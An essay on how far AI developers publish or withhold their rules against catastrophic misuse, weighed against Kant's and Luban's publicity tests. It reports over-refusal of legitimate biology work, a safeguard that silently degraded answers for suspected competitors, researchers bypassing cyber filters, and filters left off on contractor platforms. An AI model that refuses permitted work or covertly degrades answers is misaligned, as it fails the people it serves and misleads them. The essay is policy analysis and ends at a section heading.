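# Publicity and secrecy in rules on dangerous AI capabilities

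## The rules in question and why their secrecy is disputed

Companies that build advanced AI systems write rules to stop people from using those systems for mass harm, such as making a biological weapon. They publish only part of these rules. The withheld parts can include what a system can do, where stronger protections start, and exactly which requests it will refuse. Governments accept some of this secrecy. California's SB 53, for example, lets large AI developers redact the safety documents that the law requires them to publish.

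In political philosophy, publicity is the requirement that people be able to know the rules that bind them. Immanuel Kant used it to test whether a policy wrongs others, and John Rawls made it a condition on the principles that govern a society's shared institutions. The requirement is harder to satisfy for rules against catastrophic misuse, because the people those rules are meant to stop can read them too if they are published.

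### Models, misuse and safeguards

The systems in question are frontier AI models, the most capable foundation models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose technologies that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can support many applications. A developer is the company that trains a model and sets the terms on which others use it. Leading developers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

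Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, as opposed to the model making a mistake or acting against its developer's wishes. Catastrophic misuse is misuse on the largest scale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing such risks, sets the threshold for newly designed weapons at an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Biology is a common example because useful and dangerous knowledge overlap in that field. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center point out that the tools that speed up drug discovery can also reduce the expertise, time and money needed to make a biological weapon.

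Developers limit misuse by training models to decline certain requests and by restricting some models or settings to people they have vetted. They also add filters, usually called classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model writes, and step in when something looks dangerous. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that hand riskier requests, including some in biology, to a weaker model. It offered a sister model, Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In the broad sense, a refusal is any case in which the system blocks a user's request for help, declines it or passes it to a weaker system.

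The Belfer Center researchers describe these safeguards as mostly voluntary. In most cases, then, the rule-maker is the company.

### Four layers of a misuse rule

A developer has to decide four things to apply the rule "Do not help anyone build a biological weapon," and it can publish or withhold each decision independently. Anthropic has published something on all four.

The prohibited use is the kind of help that a model must not give. Anthropic's public *Usage Policy* forbids using its products to design, produce, acquire or deploy biological weapons. It also forbids altering a biological agent to make it deadlier, more contagious or more resistant to medical countermeasures.

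A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer says that stronger safeguards are required. Anthropic has two for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's leading specialists (a few hundred people, in Anthropic's illustration) to develop a new weapon from start to finish. At the lower threshold, the company promises filters, access controls for trusted users, and continual attempts to break its own defences. At the higher one, it promises protections at least that strong for a wider set of uses. Anthropic wrote these thresholds and can change them, and its public log shows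 that it revised the higher one in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

The capability finding is a factual claim, based on testing, about what a particular model can do. It can be false, unlike a threshold, which is a decision. Anthropic's post *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, meaning abilities that the person could not find anywhere else. The post does not tie this finding to either threshold. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page gives a similar warning about the later version.

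The refusal trigger is the exact point at which a model or filter blocks, reroutes or refuses a request. For Fable 5, Anthropic trains its biology filter on a collection of rules that it calls a constitution. The filter catches plainly harmful requests and dual-use ones, where the same work could serve medicine or a weapon. Dual use is common in biology. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. The filter also blocks a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless. At launch this margin included almost all of biology. Anthropic rewrote the constitution in August, and in its own tests the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to that model.

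A request can set off the filter without violating the prohibition. A student who asked Fable 5 an ordinary question about viruses in June did nothing the *Usage Policy* forbids, but could easily have been blocked. Anthropic acknowledges this in the policy, telling users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. When the company changed what triggers the filter in August, it did not need to change the prohibition. Someone who has read only the prohibition therefore knows what Anthropic wants to prevent, but rather little about how the model will respond to a given request. Whether "the rule" is public has to be asked of each layer separately, because one layer can be public while another is secret.

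### Legitimacy and the claim to know

Legitimacy is a rule-maker's right to impose rules on others, which is separate from whether the rules are wise or effective. Even if the filter worked perfectly and nobody ever got useful help with a weapon, it would still be an open question whether a company had the right to decide which biologists may use the best available tool, and on what terms.

Philosophers worked out this distinction mainly for states. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), a merely effective authority claims a right to rule and people go along with it, whereas a legitimate authority actually has the right. Philip Pettit holds that a state may impose a perfectly just order and still be illegitimate, if it imposes that order in the wrong way. Bernard Williams argued that a state has to provide security in order to be legitimate,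 but that it also owes a justification of how it provides it. Williams's point fits misuse rules closely, because security is what developers say the rules are for. (Max Weber used the word differently, for people's belief that an authority is rightful. A company could have legitimacy in that sense just by being widely trusted, whether or not it deserved to be.)

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that such standards have some force wherever the stakes are high and someone governs, which means deciding, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. This includes companies that govern through computer systems, for example by setting which prompts ChatGPT will refuse. Justifying the ends of such power is not enough, because how it is used and who holds it must also be justified.

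A developer could reply that it is only a seller declining a sale, and that the customer is free to try a competitor. That is a fair reply for many refusals, and it makes the demand on a company weaker than the demand on a state. But it is no answer to people who were never customers and would suffer if the filter failed. Lazar also concedes that a good enough end could make the use of illegitimate power permissible all things considered, which matters a great deal when the aim is to prevent mass death. On this view, using that power would still be objectionable in some respect, and it would be permissible only if no less objectionable means would achieve a comparable end.

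The plainest reason for entitling people to know the rules that bind them is that they cannot adjust their conduct to a rule they have never seen. Lazar adds two more. People cannot hold the powerful to account if they cannot tell whether the powerful are keeping to their limits. And authorising someone to exercise power in secret is worth little, because it resembles consenting to something without knowing what it is. Lazar imagines a state that uses its power for good ends but whose citizens have no way of finding out whether it does so rightfully, and thinks it almost true by definition that such a state could not be legitimate. Lazar asks only that a reasonably competent citizen be able to work out whether those in power are acting legitimately and with proper authority, which does not require access to every detail of the system.

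Publishing a misuse rule lets people judge the rule and its maker, including whether the threshold is sensible, whether the finding is sound, and whether the filter blocks too much or too little. Secrecy is disputed because some of the information they need may also help an attacker. For example, a biologist who suspects that the safety margin around Fable 5's filter is too wide wants to know where the boundary runs and why, and someone looking for a phrasing that gets past the filter wants to know the same things.

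Outside testing runs into the same difficulty. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a post on tests of how AI systems handle biological research tasks, reports that refusals depend more on the wording of a request than on the underlying biology. A harmless task may be refused because it contains a flagged keyword, while a hazard hidden in a data file goes unnoticed. Scientists who are wrongly refused need this information to complain, and the public needs it to question the safeguard, but it also describes a weakness in general terms. The dispute is mostly about information that could help people both challenge a safeguard and evade it, and people also disagree about how much information is of this kind.

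### Who is affected

Ordinary users encounter the rule most often but are usually least affected by it. When Anthropic narrowed its filter, it expected them to notice improvements in everyday matters such as interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology. Before that, a weaker model could end up answering such questions, which was an annoyance for most people but more serious for someone worried about a test result.

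Researchers lose more, because the filters do not yet reliably separate dangerous requests from legitimate ones. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio stresses in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that the vast majority of AI use in biology is legitimate and that only a narrow slice of knowledge needs guarding. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Watson and colleagues, 2026), the study behind LatchBio's post, tested 16 configurations, each a model paired with the software that runs it, on 61 routine tasks adapted from published science. The most permissive configuration refused 7% of these legitimate tasks and the strictest refused 74%.

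Some users whose requests were refused have described the experience. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, is by a subscriber of about three years who uses the company's tools for genomics, teaching and laboratory planning. The subscriber reports receiving a warning, asking for whatever part of the answer was allowed, and getting the same warning again. The subscriber accepts the need for safeguards but objects to a system that seems unable to tell ordinary academic work from dangerous work. *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research* recounts how one model declined to help another scientist with a vaccine and the Chinese model DeepSeek then helped design it. The scientist asks what the safeguard had achieved. These individual complaints cannot show how common the problem is, but they do show that refused users lack an explanation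 of which requests are blocked and why theirs were.

Sometimes a developer goes beyond refusing a request and cuts off the user. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which relays reporting by The New York Times, Anthropic in 2026 cut off several users whose activity looked close to weapons research. The users had evaded geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work, but Anthropic did not know whether they meant to develop a pathogen.

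Third parties bear the risk if a developer sets the line badly, and most of them have never agreed to any terms of service. Wintermute and colleagues also ran 46 fictional tasks that looked like real research but concealed a biological hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62%, so even the configuration that refused most often let more than a third through. The team had designed the tasks to deceive, and letting one through is far from producing a weapon. Still, a member of the public who wants to know how well the safeguards work has reason to find the spread disturbing. Unlike a researcher whose requests are refused, that person cannot learn much by using the product and depends almost entirely on what developers and testers choose to publish.

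### Three motives for secrecy

A developer may keep part of a rule secret because disclosure would help someone cause harm, or because a competitor could copy its methods. It may also worry that a poor test result could damage its reputation or prompt a legislature to regulate it.

Companies openly acknowledge the first two of these. Anthropic says it may redact its published risk reports to protect public safety, intellectual property and personal privacy, and to meet legal obligations. Governments give similar reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) lists trade secrets, defence and privacy among the usual reasons public authorities deny access to documents. The commercial motive is respectable in ordinary business, but it needs a separate justification here because a company's interest in its trade secrets does not protect anyone from a weapon.

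Anthropic's list, which the company describes as incomplete, unsurprisingly omits avoiding embarrassment. One can take this motive seriously without assuming bad faith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, in discussing freedom-of-information laws, that officials who know the public may be watching can behave better but also get better at hiding their more problematic conduct, for example by talking instead of writing things down. Developers face comparable pressures in an industry where Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas".

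A company may also have several motives for keeping the same information secret. If it withholds a test in which its biology filter failed, publication might have helped attackers get past the filter, revealed a method to rivals and drawn regulators' attention. Its staff may sincerely give safety as the reason, but an outsider who sees only that something is missing can't tell how much of the secrecy safety alone would justify.

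## What developers publish and withhold about thresholds and refusals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework describing the dangerous abilities they look for in a model and what they will do when they find them. They also publish usage policies for customers and, when they release a model, a system card or model card describing their tests and safeguards. Some of these documents now also serve legal purposes. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but it still treats its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

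Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are most open about what they forbid and least open about what makes a filter refuse a request. Anthropic and OpenAI ban malicious biological, chemical and cyber work in their usage policies, and Google has a general policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI products. The companies differ more in what they publish about capability thresholds.

### How the thresholds are worded

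In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with what that person could do with 2021 tools. The level above, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole production process without a human. OpenAI has in mind harm on a scale where thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or where economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

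Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one main threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it by giving people with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". The baseline for this uplift is a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind has developed specific scenarios for each type of risk but does not set them out alongside the threshold.

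Anthropic's higher threshold for weapons now depends on whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

Someone has to decide what counts as meaningful assistance, a severe scale or a functional substitute, because none of these thresholds is a test score. The companies differ in how much of that decision they disclose.

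### From a threshold to a finding

OpenAI publishes the most detail. It pairs its automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a given level. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High level in biology, all on laboratory troubleshooting or tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. For three of them, the indicative threshold is roughly the score that only the top fifth of human experts reached. For the tacit-knowledge test, it is the score a person would get by always choosing the experts' most common answer.

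| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts each refusal as a correct answer because OpenAI trains Astra to refuse some of the questions in the tests. This gives a cautious upper estimate of what the model knows. Astra passed three of the four tests with this adjustment, but would have failed the tacit-knowledge test without it. OpenAI suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are close to saturated, meaning that models score too high for the results to be informative, and it may retire them. It concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High, but said that laboratory studies with human participants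 might change that conclusion.

This is a judgement informed by numbers, in line with OpenAI's promise in the framework to use "holistic judgment", which includes weighing how sound each test is. An outside biologist can at least see where to object, for example by arguing that the one failed test is the most realistic of the four.

The thresholds are less firm at the Critical level. OpenAI replaced two of its three earlier tests and now uses four, including one in which the model predicts how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals. Astra's best score on that test was 0.45, against an indicative threshold of 0.75. OpenAI set the threshold after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that it was difficult to choose. Astra fell short on all four tests, so OpenAI did not treat it as Critical in biology.

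The opposite happened in cybersecurity. One of two ways for a model to reach the Critical level is to produce, without human involvement, working zero-day exploits of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. By September 1, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met it.

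The main evidence came from experts who set Astra to work on widely used software without guiding it. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, which Astra took another 12 hours to break into. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account in under 12 hours. These results are alarming, but a browser and an operating system may not count as "many" critical systems. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have decided that the evidence fell just short of the threshold, but it chose the more cautious reading. It withheld product names, configurations and how the exploits worked because some systems may still be unpatched.

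In February, OpenAI had likewise applied the stronger safeguards to a coding model, although the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card acknowledged that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High in cybersecurity.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. It delayed parts of Astra's development, tightened its controls, decided that the safeguards were sufficient and released the model on September 3. The company's leaders relied on an internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI published a summary that left out details that might help attackers. The public can therefore follow the reasoning behind the finding that Astra is dangerous more easily than the reasoning behind the finding that its safeguards are adequate.

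Google DeepMind publishes less about how it applies the wording to reach a decision. It uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. These may draw on test results, expert opinion and other information, but the framework gives no figures for them. If a model sets off an alert but staff judge that it is still far from the critical level, they may move the threshold. The company says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

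Google reports its conclusions about individual models in model cards. The disclosure commitment in Google DeepMind's framework mostly concerns governments. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities. Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning in periodic Risk Reports, though it redacts parts of them.

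### How thresholds change

All three companies can rewrite their own thresholds, and have done so. In 2025 OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in its decisions. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as it publicly acknowledged the change and stayed more protective than the rival. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower level for weapons risks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". According to Frontier Risk, this was the only version of the framework published without a press release.

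Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report from August 2026 reflects changes to two thresholds, one for AI that automates AI research and one for novel chemical and biological weapons.

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's risk report, notes that Anthropic still rates the risk from research automation as low, but with less conviction because its best task-based tests have saturated. The remaining evidence is less exact. Claude writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's production systems, and the company believes its research is significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast. A threshold based on how much AI speeds up research can remain usable after a particular test stops being informative, but only Anthropic is in a position to estimate the speed of its own research.

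The change to the weapons threshold is easier to assess. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant threat actors. The Next Web reports that it now covers AI that could functionally substitute for scarce experts. In the same Risk Report, Anthropic says that its models may provide significant uplift to those actors but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, that finding would have strongly suggested that the models had crossed the threshold.

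There is a reasonable case for the new wording. A well-funded team can already hire competent scientists but lacks the rare specialist, and a threshold should track what is holding people back. Even so, Anthropic changed the threshold at about the time its models reached the old one. Because the company published both versions, outsiders can notice this and ask for an explanation, but they cannot tell from the wordings whether the change came from a better understanding of the threat or from the burden of complying with the old threshold.

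### What Fable 5 users learned about refusals

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). If a filter flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, unless the user preferred to have it blocked. Opus 5 now answers the flagged biology requests.

When a filter triggers a switch to another model, users see a notice and a label showing which model answered, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. If they turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead and they can edit the message. The page lists the kinds of request that may trigger a switch and states that the filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A user may therefore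 know that a filter fired without knowing which sentence triggered it, and the user may not have typed that sentence.

LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* describes a safeguard that made Fable 5 silently give worse answers to people whom Anthropic suspected of building competing AI models. After users objected, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. The help page now lists a narrow set of AI development tasks alongside the other categories.

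In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic also said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so it would have to block more harmless requests while it improved the filters. This is plausible, since someone who knows that a request has failed can try another wording. But the company did not quantify the effect, and from the start it had given notice for biology and cybersecurity, where the potential harm is much greater. It's hard to see why secrecy would have been more necessary for AI development.

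The published figures don't show how often the filters affect biologists. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's early data at launch, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to Opus. That average covers all users, most of whom were not asking about biology. Biologists had a very different experience because the filter at first blocked almost all biology, as Anthropic had intended. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" went to the weaker model. The 85% cut in biology switches in August is relative, so it doesn't show what share of biologists' questions still go to Opus.

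Anthropic has been more precise about how often its filters catch misuse than about how often they flag harmless requests. In June, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also said the filter would flag harmless coding requests "more often", but gave no figure.

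Anthropic evidently has better figures. It explains on its help page that it charges for some requests in biology, distillation and AI development even when the filter blocks them before the model has written anything. It describes these as the categories with the lowest rates of wrongly blocked requests as of September 2026. It does not give the rates, so customers cannot check the basis for these charges, though they can report a mistaken block through a feedback button or, for API requests, an appeal form.

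### Rerouting and error rates at OpenAI

OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model it released in February. When its systems detected suspicious cyber activity, they sent the user's requests to an older model. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes the company as saying it planned to add notices in all versions of the product, which implies some users were not getting them at first. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a visible notice and a command for reporting mistakes, both in place by April. Both companies therefore expanded notice to users after launch.

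The trigger for the safeguard is still vague. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for software developers, says that the company may temporarily limit access if "certain thresholds" are met and may occasionally flag legitimate security work. These thresholds concern a customer's activity and are unrelated to the capability thresholds in the framework.

Whether a safeguard is triggered can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and gives vetted users more freedom. In one set of tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit under the standard safeguards and 92% under a programme for approved defenders. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* likewise mentions "account trust signals". Because the same request can get different responses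 for different users, a particular user would not know what to expect even from a complete list of restricted topics.

OpenAI gives examples of biology help it restricts for ordinary users, including troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus and improving a method for growing a toxin. It withholds the detailed policies behind these restrictions, along with three attack scenarios it uses to test the safeguards.

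OpenAI has, however, published error rates of the kind missing from Anthropic's posts on Fable 5. SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from about 1%. In OpenAI's own test of the model without its filters, wrongful refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. Both tests used questions written or selected for testing, so the rate of wrongful refusals among real biologists could be higher or lower.

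In its framework, Google DeepMind lists the kinds of safeguards it may use, such as monitoring, user verification and account moderation. It does not say there where refusals begin or how many of them are mistaken.

### What outsiders learn only from the developer

A company can publish its rule accurately and still fail to apply it. Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological filters had not been running on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The Next Web explains that a setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so finding a suspicious conversation later required going back to the raw transcripts.

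Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, in many cases too weakly to stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

After learning of the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model search every message the contractors had sent. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises that deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. The company still raised its February assessment of non-novel chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

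Nobody could have discovered this by reading Anthropic's policies, although the prohibition and the thresholds were public throughout. Fable 5's notices would not have revealed it, because a filter that is switched off produces no notice. The February Risk Report did not reveal it either, because Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk when it wrote the report.

The commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose, on the condition that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders cannot check this. Companies that disclose less are even harder to judge, because silence about failures can mean that there were none, that nobody looked, or that the company withheld them. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards,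 so Anthropic's openness makes it look worse than its competitors.

The table rates what each developer makes public about its rules. It does not rate how well the developer follows them.

| Layer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Public | Public | Public |
| Capability threshold | Public, in words | Public, in words, with indicative test scores for biology | Partly public: wording, but no figures for alert thresholds |
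| Capability finding | Partly public: conclusions and much of the reasoning, with redactions | Partly public: conclusions and many scores, without exploit details | Partly public: conclusions in model cards, with fuller details intended for governments in serious cases |
| Refusal trigger | Partly public: categories, examples and notices, but few error rates | Partly public: categories, examples and some error rates, but not the detailed policies | Withheld: the framework lists only kinds of safeguard |

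## Kant's test of whether a policy could be made public

A developer that does not disclose what triggers a refusal, or that withholds a test result, has a policy about secrecy as well as a policy about weapons. In the second appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), an essay on how states could end war, Kant proposed a test for policies that depend on secrecy. He wanted a simple way to recognise when politics violates people's rights.

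Kant had rulers and states in mind. Extending the test to companies relies on Lazar's argument that companies can govern too.

### The two formulas

Under Kant's main formula, which is negative, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim is "incompatible with publicity" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy translation). A maxim is the policy on which someone acts, stated with its purpose, such as "promise to repay money that I know I cannot repay, in order to get a loan" rather than just "borrow money".

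Kant gives two reasons for the formula. The first is that if revealing my maxim would defeat its purpose, I can succeed only by keeping it secret. The second is that if revealing it would inevitably turn everyone against me, Kant thinks this can only be because the maxim threatens everyone with injustice. *The Affirmative Principle of Publicity* (2009), from a blog series on Kant's political philosophy, finds the first argument weaker. A wartime spy needs secrecy to succeed, but that alone hardly makes spying unjust. Kant mentioned only the first argument in a draft quoted in Novak (2025), *Kant's principle of publicity, global governance, and international negotiations*.

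At the end of the appendix Kant added an affirmative formula: a maxim that needs publicity to achieve its purpose agrees with both right and politics. He reasoned that a policy that works only if people know about it must serve an end they share and deserve their trust. A ban on using a model to design biological weapons partly fits this description, because it can guide only users who have heard of it.

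The blog's author considers the affirmative formula the more important one, since a maxim can survive publicity and still be unjust. But the formula seems too generous, because a gang that runs a protection racket also needs shopkeepers to know about its threats. Kant put off explaining it and, as Novak notes, never did. The formula also helps little with secrets, because a policy of hiding something rarely needs to be announced to succeed.

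### Kant's examples

Kant's first example is rebellion. He accepts that a tyrant who loses power suffers no injustice, but still denies that the people may rebel. If the people announced, while founding their state, that they would sometimes use force against its head, they would be claiming a lawful power over that person. That person would then not really be the head, and the state they meant to found could not exist. Would-be rebels therefore have to hide their maxim, while the ruler can openly threaten them with death.

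In another example, a state has promised aid or territory to a second state and now believes that its own survival depends on breaking the promise. Its ruler claims to have two roles. As sovereign, the ruler made the promise and answers to nobody, but as the state's highest official, the ruler has a duty to the state and may cancel the promise. This policy works only while other states trust the ruler's word. If the ruler announced it, they would lose that trust and either avoid alliances with the state or unite to resist it.

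Kant also considers a large state that wants to absorb a small one dividing its territory. If it declared this policy, the small states would soon unite against it, or other great powers would compete for the same territory. Kant reasons similarly about small states that plan to attack a growing power before it attacks them. If they announced their plan, the growing power would strike first.

The example of the promise is the most convincing, because the wrong itself provokes the reaction that defeats the ruler's purpose. Other states refuse to deal with a ruler whose word is worthless. In the rebellion example, the outcome depends largely on who is stronger. Paul Formosa observes in *'All Politics must bend its knee before Right'* that a strong revolutionary party facing a weak government could publish its aims and still win, but the justice of a rebellion surely does not depend on the size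 of the rebels' army. Kant's argument about founding a state avoids this objection, but it has more to do with his theory of sovereignty than with secrecy.

### Running the test

Kant did not set the test out as a procedure, but his examples suggest one:

1. State the maxim, including its purpose.
2. Suppose that everyone it affects hears it.
3. Ask whether the purpose could still succeed.
4. Ask whether the announcement would give everyone a justified reason to resist.

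The promise-breaking ruler fails at both of the last two steps. The wartime spy fails at step 3, but not obviously at step 4.

A maxim can pass the test and still be wrong. Kant says that the negative formula can only identify injustice, and that those with decidedly superior power have no need to conceal their plans. For example, a developer with no serious competitor could announce that it will refuse requests from any laboratory that criticises it. The laboratories would be furious, but they might have to keep quiet and keep paying, so the developer would still achieve its purpose. If a maxim failed only when announcing it would defeat its purpose, more powerful wrongdoers could get more wrongs past the test. Step 4 corrects for this only if it concerns the resistance that people would be justified in offering, whether or not they are strong enough to offer it.

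The test also allows actual secrecy, because it applies to the maxim and not to every fact about the action. Police may keep the date of a raid secret, and an army may hide where it stores its weapons in peacetime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's motives do not all have to be fit for publication either. A police chief who hopes the raid will lead to a promotion is still acting on a maxim of catching criminals by surprise. A motive can be hard to distinguish from a purpose, but a purpose belongs in the maxim if it shapes the policy. If the chief raided only the gangs that made headlines, the hope of promotion would belong in the maxim too.

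### Luban's reading

In *The Publicity Principle* (1996), the legal philosopher David Luban contrasts Kant with Plato and Machiavelli, who thought successful government needs lies. Luban restates Kant's formula as a question officials can ask themselves: could I still get away with this if people knew what I was doing and why?

In a review of *The Theory of Institutional Design* (1998), which contains Luban's chapter, the economist Dennis Coates summarises Luban as arguing that a policy is probably unjust if a government cannot trust the judgement of ordinary citizens to affirm it. Luban accepts exceptions, such as keeping secret the date on which a government will devalue its currency. He does not want a vote or an opinion poll to settle whether a policy is just, since a majority can endorse injustice.

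Luban defends the principle by arguing that no method of selection reliably picks out wise and public-spirited policymakers, so the people in charge have no more claim to intelligence, benevolence or infallibility than the rest of us. If such a method existed, Luban would see no reason to object when the people it selected hid things from everyone else for the general good. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, had more faith in an enlightened few. He thought that secrecy could make an action right that would be wrong in the open, and that it was best to keep this opinion fairly secret as well.

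AI developers could object that they are wiser than the public about their own models, and they do know much more about where a filter is weak. But this expertise does not qualify them to decide how much their commercial interests should count against a stranger's safety. They also make mistakes even about their own systems, as Anthropic did with the filters on its contractor platforms.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Kant never explains why a self-defeating maxim should be unjust. It endorses Luban's suggestion that self-defeat is a sign of injustice only if whatever defeats the purpose rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. For example, states that shun a promise-breaker have such grounds, but gangsters who leave town because they have heard about a raid do not.

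### Which public has to hear the maxim

Kant's test is hypothetical, in that a maxim must be able to survive publicity but nobody has to publish it. Novak points out that one person can run the test alone, which is odd for a principle of publicity. On an interpretation that Novak takes from the Kant scholar Kevin Davis, the imagined audience is rational, disinterested and concerned with the general interest. Real audiences can be ignorant or prejudiced, and might applaud an injustice.

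But the reactions in Kant's own examples come from ordinary, self-interested states, and it is unclear how they would apply to an ideal audience. *The Affirmative Principle of Publicity* suggests that the two audiences are not so different, because the ideal public is what an actual public would become if it consistently applied the standards already implicit in its debates. Formosa similarly links the test to Kant's idea that a law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly consent to it. Formosa argues that a survey cannot establish whether the people could consent, but that judging this well requires hearing everyone's opinion.

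A purely hypothetical test is weak in practice because the people with something to hide are the ones who imagine the public's reaction. Luban answers that officials are most likely to choose policies that could withstand publicity if they expect to face it. Rawls requires that people can in fact know the principles they live under. *Publicity in morality* notes that he traces this publicity requirement back through Kurt Baier to Kant.

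Anthropic's hidden safeguard against suspected competitors illustrates the difference. The company presumably thought the policy defensible until real users objected. Their anger gave the company an objection to answer, though it did not prove the policy unjust, since some of them may have had interests of their own.

### Three reasons for hiding something

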